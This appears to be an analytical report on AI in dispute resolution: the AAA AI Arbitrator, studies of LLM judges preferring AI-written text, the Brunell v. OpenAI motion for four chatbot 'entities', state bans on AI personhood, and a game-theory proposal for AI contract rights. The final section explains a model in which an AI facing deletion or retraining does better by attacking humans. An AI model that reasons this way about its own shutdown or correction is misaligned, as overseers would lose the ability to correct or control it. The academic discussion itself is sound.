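The AAA controls the system, and the parties can only accept or refuse the whole process. The AAA's rules don't name the underlying model or require notice when it changes. The human arbitrator must disclose any financial interest in the outcome, but the rules place no similar duty on the companies that built the system. If McKinsey had a dispute with a contractor over an office refurbishment, the contractor would have good reason to ask who had designed and tested the software. A model developer would have an even clearer conflict if its own model were deciding its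 dispute, because it might know the model's tendencies or be able to alter them.

The way the system is paid for creates a milder conflict of interest. A builder that names the AAA in 400 contracts is worth more to the AAA than an electrician who uses it once. The same is true in human arbitration, but Meliniotis points out that human biases vary from person to person, whereas a developer's choices affect every case its model handles.

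Frequent users can also learn how the system behaves. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit a dispute and get a simulated decision based on "the same reasoning and analysis" as the AI Arbitrator. The simulator could help people settle early, but it could also let the builder test several versions of its argument, file the best one, and reuse what it learns in later disputes.

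The Kleros team suggests lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a procedure for objecting, and panels of several models. Kleros uses randomly chosen panels of people, so the team has a commercial interest in the idea. Choosing the models at random after the dispute arises would make it harder for a company to pick a favourable one or rehearse against it. But a company that chose the pool and filled it with models that favour companies would gain almost as much as before.

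A majority vote also can't remove a leaning that most of the models share. The two Claude versions agreed on four customer wins. ChatGPT found for the customer only three times, so it could have supplied the second vote in at most three more cases. A panel of all three would have ruled for the customer in four to seven of the 99 disputes. If Opus 4.7's 14 customer wins were closer to the right number, the panel would have made the results worse.

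### Does the arbitrator still judge?

Meliniotis thinks that AI assistance threatens human judgment more than full automation does. An AI system that summarises the case has already selected the facts to treat as important. The arbitrator then reads the file with that summary in mind, and may never notice that the email about the sockets deserved more attention. If the summaries are usually good, the arbitrator has less reason to go back to the documents. Over time, the arbitrator ends up only editing the system's decisions, or issuing them unchanged.

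He also expects this to weaken the case for keeping humans at all. Once AI drafts are better than most arbitrators' work, people who defend them for their speed and consistency will struggle to explain why a human should still sign them. He would let arbitrators use AI for clerical tasks and, at most, to help express conclusions they have already reached, but not to summarise submissions or identify issues, which are central functions of the AI Arbitrator.

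This seems too strict for a dispute over a few sockets. The parties can correct the AAA's summaries, which gives them some protection against a misleading one. Meliniotis doubts that this safeguard will last, because opponents seldom agree on a summary and there will be pressure to save time. Researchers could test his worry about framing by having arbitrators decide the same files with and without the summaries. His argument about responsibility depends instead on the arbitrator having enough time to form a view. The $2,500 fee has to cover the AAA's costs and the arbitrator's pay. If the AAA kept $1,000 and the arbitrator charged $375 an hour, the remaining $1,500 would pay for four hours, which is enough to read the electrician's emails but not a thousand pages about a delayed hospital.

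The main reply is that, without AI, many small claims would get no hearing at all. An electrician who writes off $6,000 because a hearing costs too much gets no human judgment either. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) lists access for disputes that nobody brings because they cost too much to arbitrate among the service's potential benefits. Parties also spend time working out whether the cost is proportional to the value of the dispute, according to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator*.

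The argument is good, but the present service only partly supports it. If $2,500 reflects a saving of 35–45%, the ordinary process would cost roughly $3,800 to $4,500. That difference might persuade the electrician to claim his $6,000, but it would not help the tenant, even if the AAA accepted housing disputes, because the fee is almost three times her $900.

A lower fee would help more people, but they would still need the other side's agreement. Someone who owes money will often refuse, so the service can reach many small claims only if contracts commit both sides before a dispute arises. Those contracts would often be standard forms that a customer or a small subcontractor can't negotiate. Oliver Roberts, who runs a legal AI company, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Fueled Alternative Dispute Resolution Is Law's Next Frontier* (2024) that large companies would probably be the first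 to adopt AI dispute resolution, bringing "unwitting consumers" with them. A clause that binds only the company that wrote it could avoid this. The electrician could then wait until he knew what the dispute was about before choosing between the quick process and an ordinary arbitrator.

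## Experiments on whether AI judges favour AI-written submissions

An AI judge may respond to how the parties write as well as to what they argue, and more and more parties write with AI. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate text it wrote, or text like it, above other text of equal quality. If a housing court's LLM has this tendency, a tenant who wrote her own claim could lose to a landlord who used a chatbot, even though she would have won on the same facts had she used one too.

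People without lawyers have the most at stake, and many more of them are in court than a few years ago. For two decades they were involved in about 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' claims. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. That was 41,490 cases, up from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Nearly all of the growth came from people bringing claims rather than defending them, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work.

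Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included lawyers' complaints and had too few from people without lawyers, so the share among people without lawyers could well be higher. The timing and the types of case are consistent with AI having caused the rise in cases, but Shah and Levy don't claim that it did, because everyone got access to chatbots at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

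AI has not obviously helped these people win. Among cases that ended within six months, they won outright less than 1% of the time both before and after chatbots arrived, although settlements rose from about 20% to 23%. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* interprets the paper more hopefully, as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer.

### The same product, described twice

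Three experiments on self-preference come from shopping, hiring and chatbot testing. None used legal briefs or involved a judge.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected 109 product advertisements, 100 abstracts of academic papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and five LLMs each wrote a new advertisement from the list. The researchers then showed the same five models each pair of advertisements in both orders and asked which product to recommend. Both texts described the same product, so only the writing could justify a preference.

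The LLMs might have chosen the AI text because it was better. To allow for this, Laurito and colleagues had research assistants make the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. The researchers count as bias only the amount by which LLMs chose AI text more often than the assistants did.

| Text | AI writer | People chose the AI text | LLMs chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
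| Product advertisements | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product advertisements | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was 53 percentage points for GPT-4's advertisements but only 17 for its abstracts. The smaller gap is probably the better guide to what might happen in court, because abstracts and legal submissions both summarise an argument for an expert reader.

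Only 13 research assistants took part, six for each kind of text, so the human figures are rough. Some models tended to pick whichever text came first. Showing each pair in both orders stops this tendency from favouring either side, but it pulls the results towards 50% and may hide part of the preference. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2023 or 2024 and now several generations old. A model a court buys in late 2026 might behave differently.

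Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questions whether the LLMs were recognising AI authorship, since nothing in the texts identified the writer. They may have been reacting to style. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept this possibility but argue that treating style as evidence of a better product is still a mistake. It would be a mistake in court too, where it makes little difference to a tenant whether the model marked her submission down because it identified her as human or because of her style.

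### A résumé with one paragraph changed

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested the preference on 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in wide use. Each model rewrote only the summary at the top, using the facts in the rest of the résumé and keeping to between 32 and 84 words, the range of the middle half of the human summaries. The model then chose between its own summary and the person's. Xu and colleagues measured bias as a difference between two probabilities:

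bias = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the other summary), for summaries of equal quality

They held quality constant with a regression that adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The larger models had biases of 67% to 82%. These figures are gaps, so a bias of 82% means the model picked its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

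A regression can't capture every aspect of good writing, so Xu and colleagues also had 18 people compare samples of the summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the human readers preferred the human-written ones. This comparison is more convincing than the regression, although only three readers judged each pair. The bias was weaker but still present when the models only polished the applicant's own summary, which is how many people use a chatbot.

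Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. They put five candidates into a pool twice, once with the original summary and once with the evaluating model's version, and asked the model to shortlist four. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real pools do not contain every candidate twice. Every AI version also came from the evaluating model, so the simulation can't separate the benefit of using that model from the benefit of using any LLM.

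### Its own writing, or any AI's?

A court could avoid a model that favours its own text by choosing another one. That would not help if all the models favour AI text in general.

In the hiring experiment, comparisons between models gave mixed results. After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

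Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for the same effect in the data from *AI–AI bias*, where all five models had acted as both writers and choosers. He fitted this equation:

share of choices for the AI text = average + appeal of this writer's text + this chooser's taste for AI text + γ + error

The term γ (gamma) applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model, so it measures any extra preference a model has for its own text. It was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Żatuchin reassigned the choosers' identities in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these gave a γ at least as large, so chance could easily explain the result. The analysis would very probably have detected a true effect of five points. All five models favoured AI text, choosing GPT-4's advertisements over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin discloses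 that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but others can check his calculations against the public data.

Newer models vary more. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 100 ordinary chatbot questions to 20 models. Two further LLMs scored the answers, and Yang and colleagues kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. A model counted as choosing an answer only if it did so in both orders. They then calculated:

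self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a comparable answer in pairs written by other models

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither significantly. The results ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese model, to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models were not reliably fairer. LLMs wrote all the answers, so the experiment didn't test whether these models still prefer AI text to human text. LLMs also produced the quality scores, and they may share the other models' preferences.

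LLM judges may share a taste because they favour familiar text. Żatuchin cites Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, who found that LLM judges score text higher when it is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If so, a tenant's angry, misspelled account of her carpet would be at a disadvantage with almost any model.

### One hundred evenly matched disputes

Suppose a court's LLM decides 100 disputes, each between a party who used AI to write her papers and a party who wrote his own, and each group deserves to win 50. If the LLM finds for the AI-written side in 65 and makes no other errors, 15 people lose because they wrote their own papers. The 65% is an assumption, though the extra 15 points are close to the 17-point gap for GPT-4's abstracts.

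The court then adds a human reviewer who reverses one in three of these errors. That corrects five decisions and leaves the result at 60 to 40, so ten people still lose cases they should have won. The reviewer might struggle to do even this well, because the cases are close and she sees only one at a time.

A preference for style should matter much less when the law clearly favours one side. For instance, GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every version of the Kansas and Nebraska accident case. If only 100 of a court's 1,000 cases were evenly matched, the 15 errors would be 1.5% of its caseload, but all of them would go against people who wrote their own papers.

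If both sides use similar AI, the advantage largely disappears. Laurito and colleagues worry about people who can't afford the best models, and their results partly support this concern. The LLMs chose GPT-4's advertisements 89% of the time but the weaker GPT-3.5's only 66%, so a tenant with a free chatbot might still be at a disadvantage against a landlord whose lawyers pay for a better one. If a court ever allowed an AI system to bring a claim in its own name, the system would presumably have the full advantage.

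### When the human reader distrusts AI

A human reviewer may instead be biased against AI-written submissions. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that 804 of the 1,353 cases in a database of AI misuse in court came from people without lawyers. A judge who has seen a few such cases has good reason to check the citations in anything that reads like a chatbot's work, but not to discount an argument whose citations turn out to be sound.

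Some evidence from real courts suggests that AI-written complaints do worse. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal complaints by people without lawyers and flagged some for signs of AI style. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged cases also tended to end at earlier stages.

This could mean that judges penalise AI writing, but the cases themselves may have been weaker. According to *The New Pro Se*, the flagged complaints contained more citations and came disproportionately from first-time filers, who may not know which claims a federal court will hear. A chatbot also makes it easy to file a claim that was never going to succeed. To separate these explanations, researchers could give judges identical papers and tell a random half of the judges that AI had written one side's papers.

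The research assistants in *AI–AI bias* chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, without knowing who had written the texts. So people do not necessarily dislike AI prose when they read it blind, and any penalty judges give it might depend more on what they believe about the author than on the writing itself.

Suppose the reviewer of the 100 disputes distrusts AI-written papers and reverses a third of all the wins for that side, whether or not they were deserved:

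| Who decides | Wins for the AI-written side | Wins for the other side | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 65 | 35 | 15 |
| LLM, and a reviewer who reverses one error in three | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| LLM, and a reviewer who distrusts AI-written papers | 43 | 57 | 27 |

The reviewer has corrected five wrong decisions but made about 17 right ones wrong. A court that checked only whether both groups won equally often would think this reviewer was doing a good job, because the totals in the last row look fairer than the LLM's, with 43 closer to 50 than 65 is.

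### What a court could do about it

Using a different model from the parties' is the weakest remedy, because the evidence suggests that models mainly favour AI text in general, whichever model wrote it. The court also wouldn't usually know which models the parties had used. Changing models might help against a company that names a model in its arbitration contracts and drafts its papers with the same one, if that model favours its own text. The replacement should come from another developer, since Żatuchin cites several studies in which models favoured text from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points.

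A common format is more promising. The federal courts already publish standard complaint forms for people without lawyers. A form for deposit disputes could ask when the landlord posted the list, when it arrived and how much he kept. Style can hardly influence how a model reads "day 34", but it could still influence how the model reads the tenant's explanation of why the stain is ordinary wear. A form may also leave no space for an unusual but important fact, such as the landlord's stay in intensive care.

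The court can also split the LLM's own task into separate questions. Yang and colleagues asked biased models to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority result. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. A court would need to replace these criteria with legal questions, such as whether posting counts as delivery.

In a blind restatement, one model rewrites both sides' papers in the same plain style, and another decides the case without seeing the originals. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. If a court got the same reduction, the AI-written side would win about 58 to 60 of the 100 disputes instead of 65. The rewriting model might drop a fact or strengthen a poor argument, so each party would need a chance to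 correct the new version of her case. The restatement should also keep the substance of each argument, so that if a chatbot found the tenant a better one, she still benefits from it.

Telling the model not to consider whether AI wrote the text is easy, but the results vary by model. In the hiring experiment, it reduced Llama 3.3 70B's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%.

Using several models seemed to work better. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o vote with two very small Llama models, the bias fell from 82% to 30%. The three models together still chose the AI text about 65% of the time, the same rate as in the 100 disputes. Most of the improvement may also have come from adding random votes. If the other two voters had tossed coins, they would have disagreed half the time, leaving GPT-4o to decide, and agreed half the time, deciding the result themselves. This alone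 would have halved the bias, to 41%.

The small models may have voted almost at random. Yang and colleagues found that one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, almost never chose the same answer after they swapped the order. Random votes make a panel less biased by making it less sensitive to everything, including the merits. A panel made up of one model that picks the right side 90% of the time and two that vote at random would be right only 70% of the time. A panel of three strong models would avoid this problem, but they might all prefer the AI-written papers.

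A court could test any of these remedies on old files, much as it would test for bias by name or income. It would make two copies of each file and have AI rewrite only the tenant's papers in one and only the landlord's in the other. A clerk would check that the facts and arguments stayed the same. If tenants won noticeably more often when AI had rewritten their papers than when it had rewritten the landlord's, the system would be favouring the AI's writing.

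## Brunell v. OpenAI, a claim brought for four AI "entities"

In the cases so far, the parties were people or companies, even when AI had written their papers. But on 4 March 2026, Seth Brunell asked a Vermont court to protect four entities, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, that he said he had found in OpenAI's software. He said that changes to the software would harm or destroy them.

Brunell asked for a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from acting until a court can hold a hearing. He wanted it issued *ex parte*, meaning before OpenAI had a chance to respond. Judge Daniel Richardson denied his motions the same evening and explained why in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (Vermont Superior Court, 2026).

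### What the motion assumed

Brunell described himself as the entities' guardian, but Richardson found no legal relationship between him and them. He wrote that the motion "skips several ontological and legal steps" by presuming that:

- the entities are autonomous beings
- they have free will
- they have rights that override OpenAI's right to control its software and business
- they are able to make Brunell their representative
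- Brunell has a legal right to bring a claim for them

This list of gaps in one motion would make a poor general test of who can be a party. A four-year-old can't appoint a representative, and no court asks whether a company has free will. Emilio's mother could bring his health claim in Colombia because the law already recognised him as a person and her as someone who could act for him. The law did not already recognise the four AI entities as persons or Brunell as someone who could act for them.

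Richardson didn't need to resolve any of this, because Brunell lacked standing. A claimant normally can't raise somebody else's rights, and if an update destroyed Ember, the injury would be Ember's. Richardson also noted that Brunell is not a lawyer, yet wanted to bring claims for "someone/something else".

Brunell also said that he himself would lose contact with the entities, and he seems to have claimed that the changes would interrupt an income, though he gave no evidence of what it was. Richardson treated his access to the software as a matter of contract. A court can award money for lost income later, so the loss is not the "irreparable harm" that an emergency order requires. Vermont's rule also requires harm to the applicant, so even conclusive proof that Ember would suffer would not have met it unless Ember counted as an applicant.

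Richardson expressly left open whether the chat logs showed that autonomous entities exist, and he did not dismiss the lawsuit. He said he would schedule a hearing on a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order, once Brunell had served the papers on OpenAI. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

### Suing through a next friend

American courts sometimes let a "next friend" sue for someone who can't, such as a child. The best-known attempt to extend this beyond humans involved a crested macaque in Indonesia that photographed itself in 2011 with a camera belonging to the photographer David Slater. The animal-rights group PETA, which called the monkey Naruto, claimed to be his next friend and sued Slater for infringing the monkey's copyright.

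The Ninth Circuit rejected PETA's claim on behalf of Naruto in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018). A next friend has to show that the party can't bring the case alone, and that the friend has a significant relationship with the party and is truly dedicated to its interests. PETA had not alleged a closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. The majority also held that animals can't have next friends unless Congress authorises it.

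This did not end the case, because an earlier Ninth Circuit decision about whales and dolphins had accepted that an animal can have standing under the Constitution. The majority disliked that decision but had to follow it, so it considered whether the Copyright Act lets animals sue and held that it does not. Naruto got further than Alara and the others because nobody doubted that he existed or could be injured, and because there was a precedent about animals to rely on.

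Brunell might do better than PETA at showing a relationship with the party he represents, if he has spent months talking to the software. He would have more trouble showing dedication, because he also claimed to earn money from the arrangement he wanted to preserve. A representative's interests can easily diverge from those of a party who can't complain. PETA settled with Slater while the appeal was pending and asked the court to dismiss it, although Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The judges refused, and suspected PETA of trying to avoid a ruling that would hurt its own cause.

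It is also unclear what a next friend of Alara would represent. A biologist could find and follow Naruto, but a chatbot character comes from a model that processes the conversation so far and any saved notes about the user. "Alara" might mean the model, the notes, or both together. If it means the notes, a software update need not delete them. If it means the model, millions of other users have talked to it too, and some of them may want the update.

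### Who answers for what an AI system does

Courts have had more practice with claims about AI systems that caused trouble for someone else. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. When he claimed the discount, Air Canada refused.

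A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case because the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Air Canada may not have made that argument so directly, since the tribunal wrote that this was "in effect" the airline's position. The tribunal answered that the chatbot was simply part of the company's website. If the landlord's chatbot assured the tenant that she would get her whole deposit back, a court that followed *Moffatt* would treat the assurance as the landlord's.

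Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity raised the harder question of who acts when a customer instructs software that another company runs. Perplexity's Comet browser has an "Assistant" that can shop for its user, including inside the user's password-protected Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant shopped in these accounts without identifying itself as AI and against Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted it on 4 August.

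To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally "accessed" its computers without authorisation. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeal turned on the word "accessed", for which there were three candidates:

| Candidate | Did it access Amazon's computers? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant | No | The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation |
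| Perplexity | No, on the evidence so far | Its servers communicated with the user's computer, not with Amazon's |
| The user | Yes | The user gave the instruction, and the user's computer communicated with Amazon |

When a user asks for a carpet cleaner, for example, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's computer carries them out. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

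The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an AI agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and courts are supposed to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It limited this holding to access under the CFAA, as applied to this software on this evidence, so the holding is not a general ruling against AI personhood. It reached the same conclusion under the California law. Both conclusions concern Amazon's likelihood of success, because the case was at the preliminary injunction stage. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. It also referred to how advanced the Assistant "currently" is and, as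 Cooley notes, left room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or communicates with a website more directly.

Because of that last limit, the holding might not apply if Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers. The user could type the same request and receive the same carpet cleaner, but Perplexity might then be the one accessing Amazon. The ruling doesn't necessarily help users either. The judges noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, so it could sue the user, as the one who accessed the site, for breaking them.

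*Moffatt* and *Amazon* concern which human or company is responsible for software, and nobody in either case argued that the AI system had interests of its own. The cases therefore offer little guidance on whether Lyra could ever have a claim.

### States that have ruled out AI personhood

Some American legislatures have tried to settle that question before a court has to. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), lawmakers in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood or AI consciousness since 2022. Four states had enacted such bills by 1 September 2026.

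| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Bans legal personhood for AI | Enacted April 2023 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Enacted 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Enacted April 2026 |
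| Oklahoma | Would forbid granting personhood to AI | Passed the House 94 to 2, died in the Senate in May 2026 |
| Ohio | Would deny AI personhood and declare it nonsentient | Three committee hearings, the last in November 2025; not enacted by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin | Would bar AI from marrying or holding other rights, and declare it not conscious | Not enacted by September 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Would deny AI personhood | Reported as pending in June 2026; not enacted by September |

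The last row may be out of date. Its source, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although the bill's companion had become law two months earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

Idaho passed its law before ChatGPT existed, when the debate was mostly about rights for animals and the environment rather than AI. The bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington copy the list of 11 excluded categories in Utah's law. That list includes AI, weather and atmospheric gases.

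According to *Idaho Legislation*, Idaho placed its ban in the chapter of its code on parties to civil lawsuits and left the legal personality of companies intact. An Idaho judge could therefore reject a claim in Ember's name by citing one sentence of the statute. But Richardson rejected Brunell's motions without such a statute. AI Frontiers therefore sees little immediate effect in these laws, and thinks they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future.

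Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, had a more practical aim. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gives the example of a company that blames a crash on the AI driving its car. His worry is reasonable. In *Moffatt*, a company tried something similar, and the tribunal rejected the attempt without needing a special law, though a Canadian small-claims decision is not binding in Oklahoma.

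A ban on AI personhood would rule out holding the software liable, but it would not settle whether liability falls on the user, the developer or the company that deployed it. That question was the whole dispute in *Amazon*. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* similarly argues that such bans do not sharpen corporate accountability and that the law can already hold several parties responsible.

Ohio's bill goes further and would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469*. A legislature can decide who counts as a legal person, because the law creates that status, but whether a machine feels anything is a question of fact. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance of AI systems having some form of inner experience within a decade. Such estimates are little better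 than educated guesses, so they are a poor basis for a permanent declaration either way.

The Regulatory Review proposes adding expiry dates to the bans, none of which has one, so that lawmakers would have to reconsider them as the science develops. It overstates the problem by saying the bans close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal its own statute, although somebody would need to campaign for repeal. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

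### What a chatbot's words can prove

Suppose a court did agree to hear a claim for Lyra. Its representative would probably start with the chat logs, which might contain a moving request not to change the software. How much such words should count depends on how much more likely they are if the request reflects a real interest:

weight of the words = P(these words, if the system has an interest in continuing) ÷ P(these words, if it has none)

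If the first probability is 90% and the second is 85%, the ratio is about 1.06. A judge who began with a 5% belief that Lyra had such an interest should move only to about 5.3% after reading the logs. These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a ratio close to one. Models learn from human writing, including many stories about machines that beg for their lives, and can produce the same pleas without having any such interest.

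The user also influences what a chatbot writes. ChatGPT told the judge in Cartagena that he was right, even though he had only asked questions. Someone who spends months addressing a chatbot as Lyra, and responds warmly whenever the text sounds alive, is likely to get more such text.

Developers have even more influence. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which the plaintiff's lawyers allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to mirror users' emotions and respond with affection. If this allegation is true, a declaration of love from that model would be evidence of a design choice.

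A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no better as evidence. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law on chatbots that act as companions to minors. According to Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026), the law bars a chatbot from producing content that could lead a minor to believe it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". The rule takes effect on 1 January, and there are obvious reasons to want it. But once an operator has tuned its chatbot to comply, a court can't treat the statement "I have no feelings" as evidence of whether the chatbot has any, because theRULE explains the statement.

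A court could at least check whether the supposed interest is stable. A neutral expert could ask the same model the same questions from a new account, without Brunell's history, and vary the wording, sometimes inviting the opposite answer. If Lyra's stated wish to continue appeared only in Brunell's account, that would be strong evidence that his conversations had produced it. The model's training would still be the most likely explanation if the wish also appeared in the new account under every wording.

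Evidence from inside the model might be more useful, because a user can't create it just by being encouraging. The Regulatory Review reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's researchers found emotion-like structures in one of the company's models and said these structures causally drive its behaviour. They cautioned that this doesn't establish whether the model feels anything. Only the developer of a commercial model can easily do such work, and in Brunell's case the developer is OpenAI, the defendant.

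Brunell got much of what a fair procedure requires. A judge read his motions within hours, gave reasons he could dispute, and offered a hearing. The court also treated OpenAI fairly by refusing to restrain it without hearing from it first. But Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember had nobody who could speak for them. If they are only characters in a chat log, nobody suffered an injustice. If they are more than that, the court had no way to find out, because it hears evidence about a party's interests only after someone entitled to bring the claim has done so.

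Courts could not sensibly appoint a lawyer for every character a chatbot user has named. They could ask for evidence beyond the chat logs before going further, and they could consider smaller remedies than freezing a product that millions of people use. For example, OpenAI could keep a copy of the old model while the case continued and still release the new one. Brunell might even be able to ask for this in his own name, to preserve evidence for his contract claim.

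## A proposal to let AI systems contract and sue, and who could judge such disputes fairly

Brunell asked a court to shield four AI entities from harm. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose more commercial rights, which would let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They aim to protect humans, and they set aside whether the AI has any welfare to protect.

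They have in mind artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans by itself. They assume its goals would partly conflict with human goals, because nobody yet knows how to prevent this. They also assume it would be "moderately powerful", meaning too capable for people to control reliably but not strong enough to fight humanity without risk.

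### Why trade might be safer than conflict

Under current law, such a system would be its owner's property. The owner could delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would side with the owner. A system that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first, and people who foresaw that would have a reason to shut it down sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their model, a human "attack" includes shutting the system down or retraining it, and an AI "attack" is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals.

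| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000. The figures are arbitrary, and only their ranking matters.

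Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the model, humans who respect that right can still make the AI work for them, which gives the AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a fight, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But the result is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that sum could give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans also give something up by respecting the right, so the AI might doubt that they would keep doing so.

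Contracts can benefit both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from each completed deal, so after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. The AI would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate its earnings, and the right to sue for deliberate damage, so that nobody could bargain by threatening to destroy it.

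The figure of 1,667 depends on how much each side values the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the simple model and write that including it would generally just mean more deals. That is true only if each side discounts the future very slightly. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, then trading forever is worth:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *d*)

The total exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it never passes 3,000, however long the trade continues. The condition is easier to meet if deals are frequent. With one deal a day, each side could value next year's trade about 20% less than this year's and still prefer peace. But an AI that expected lawmakers to cancel its rights in three years would expect only 1,095 daily deals, worth 3,285, so it would do better to attack.

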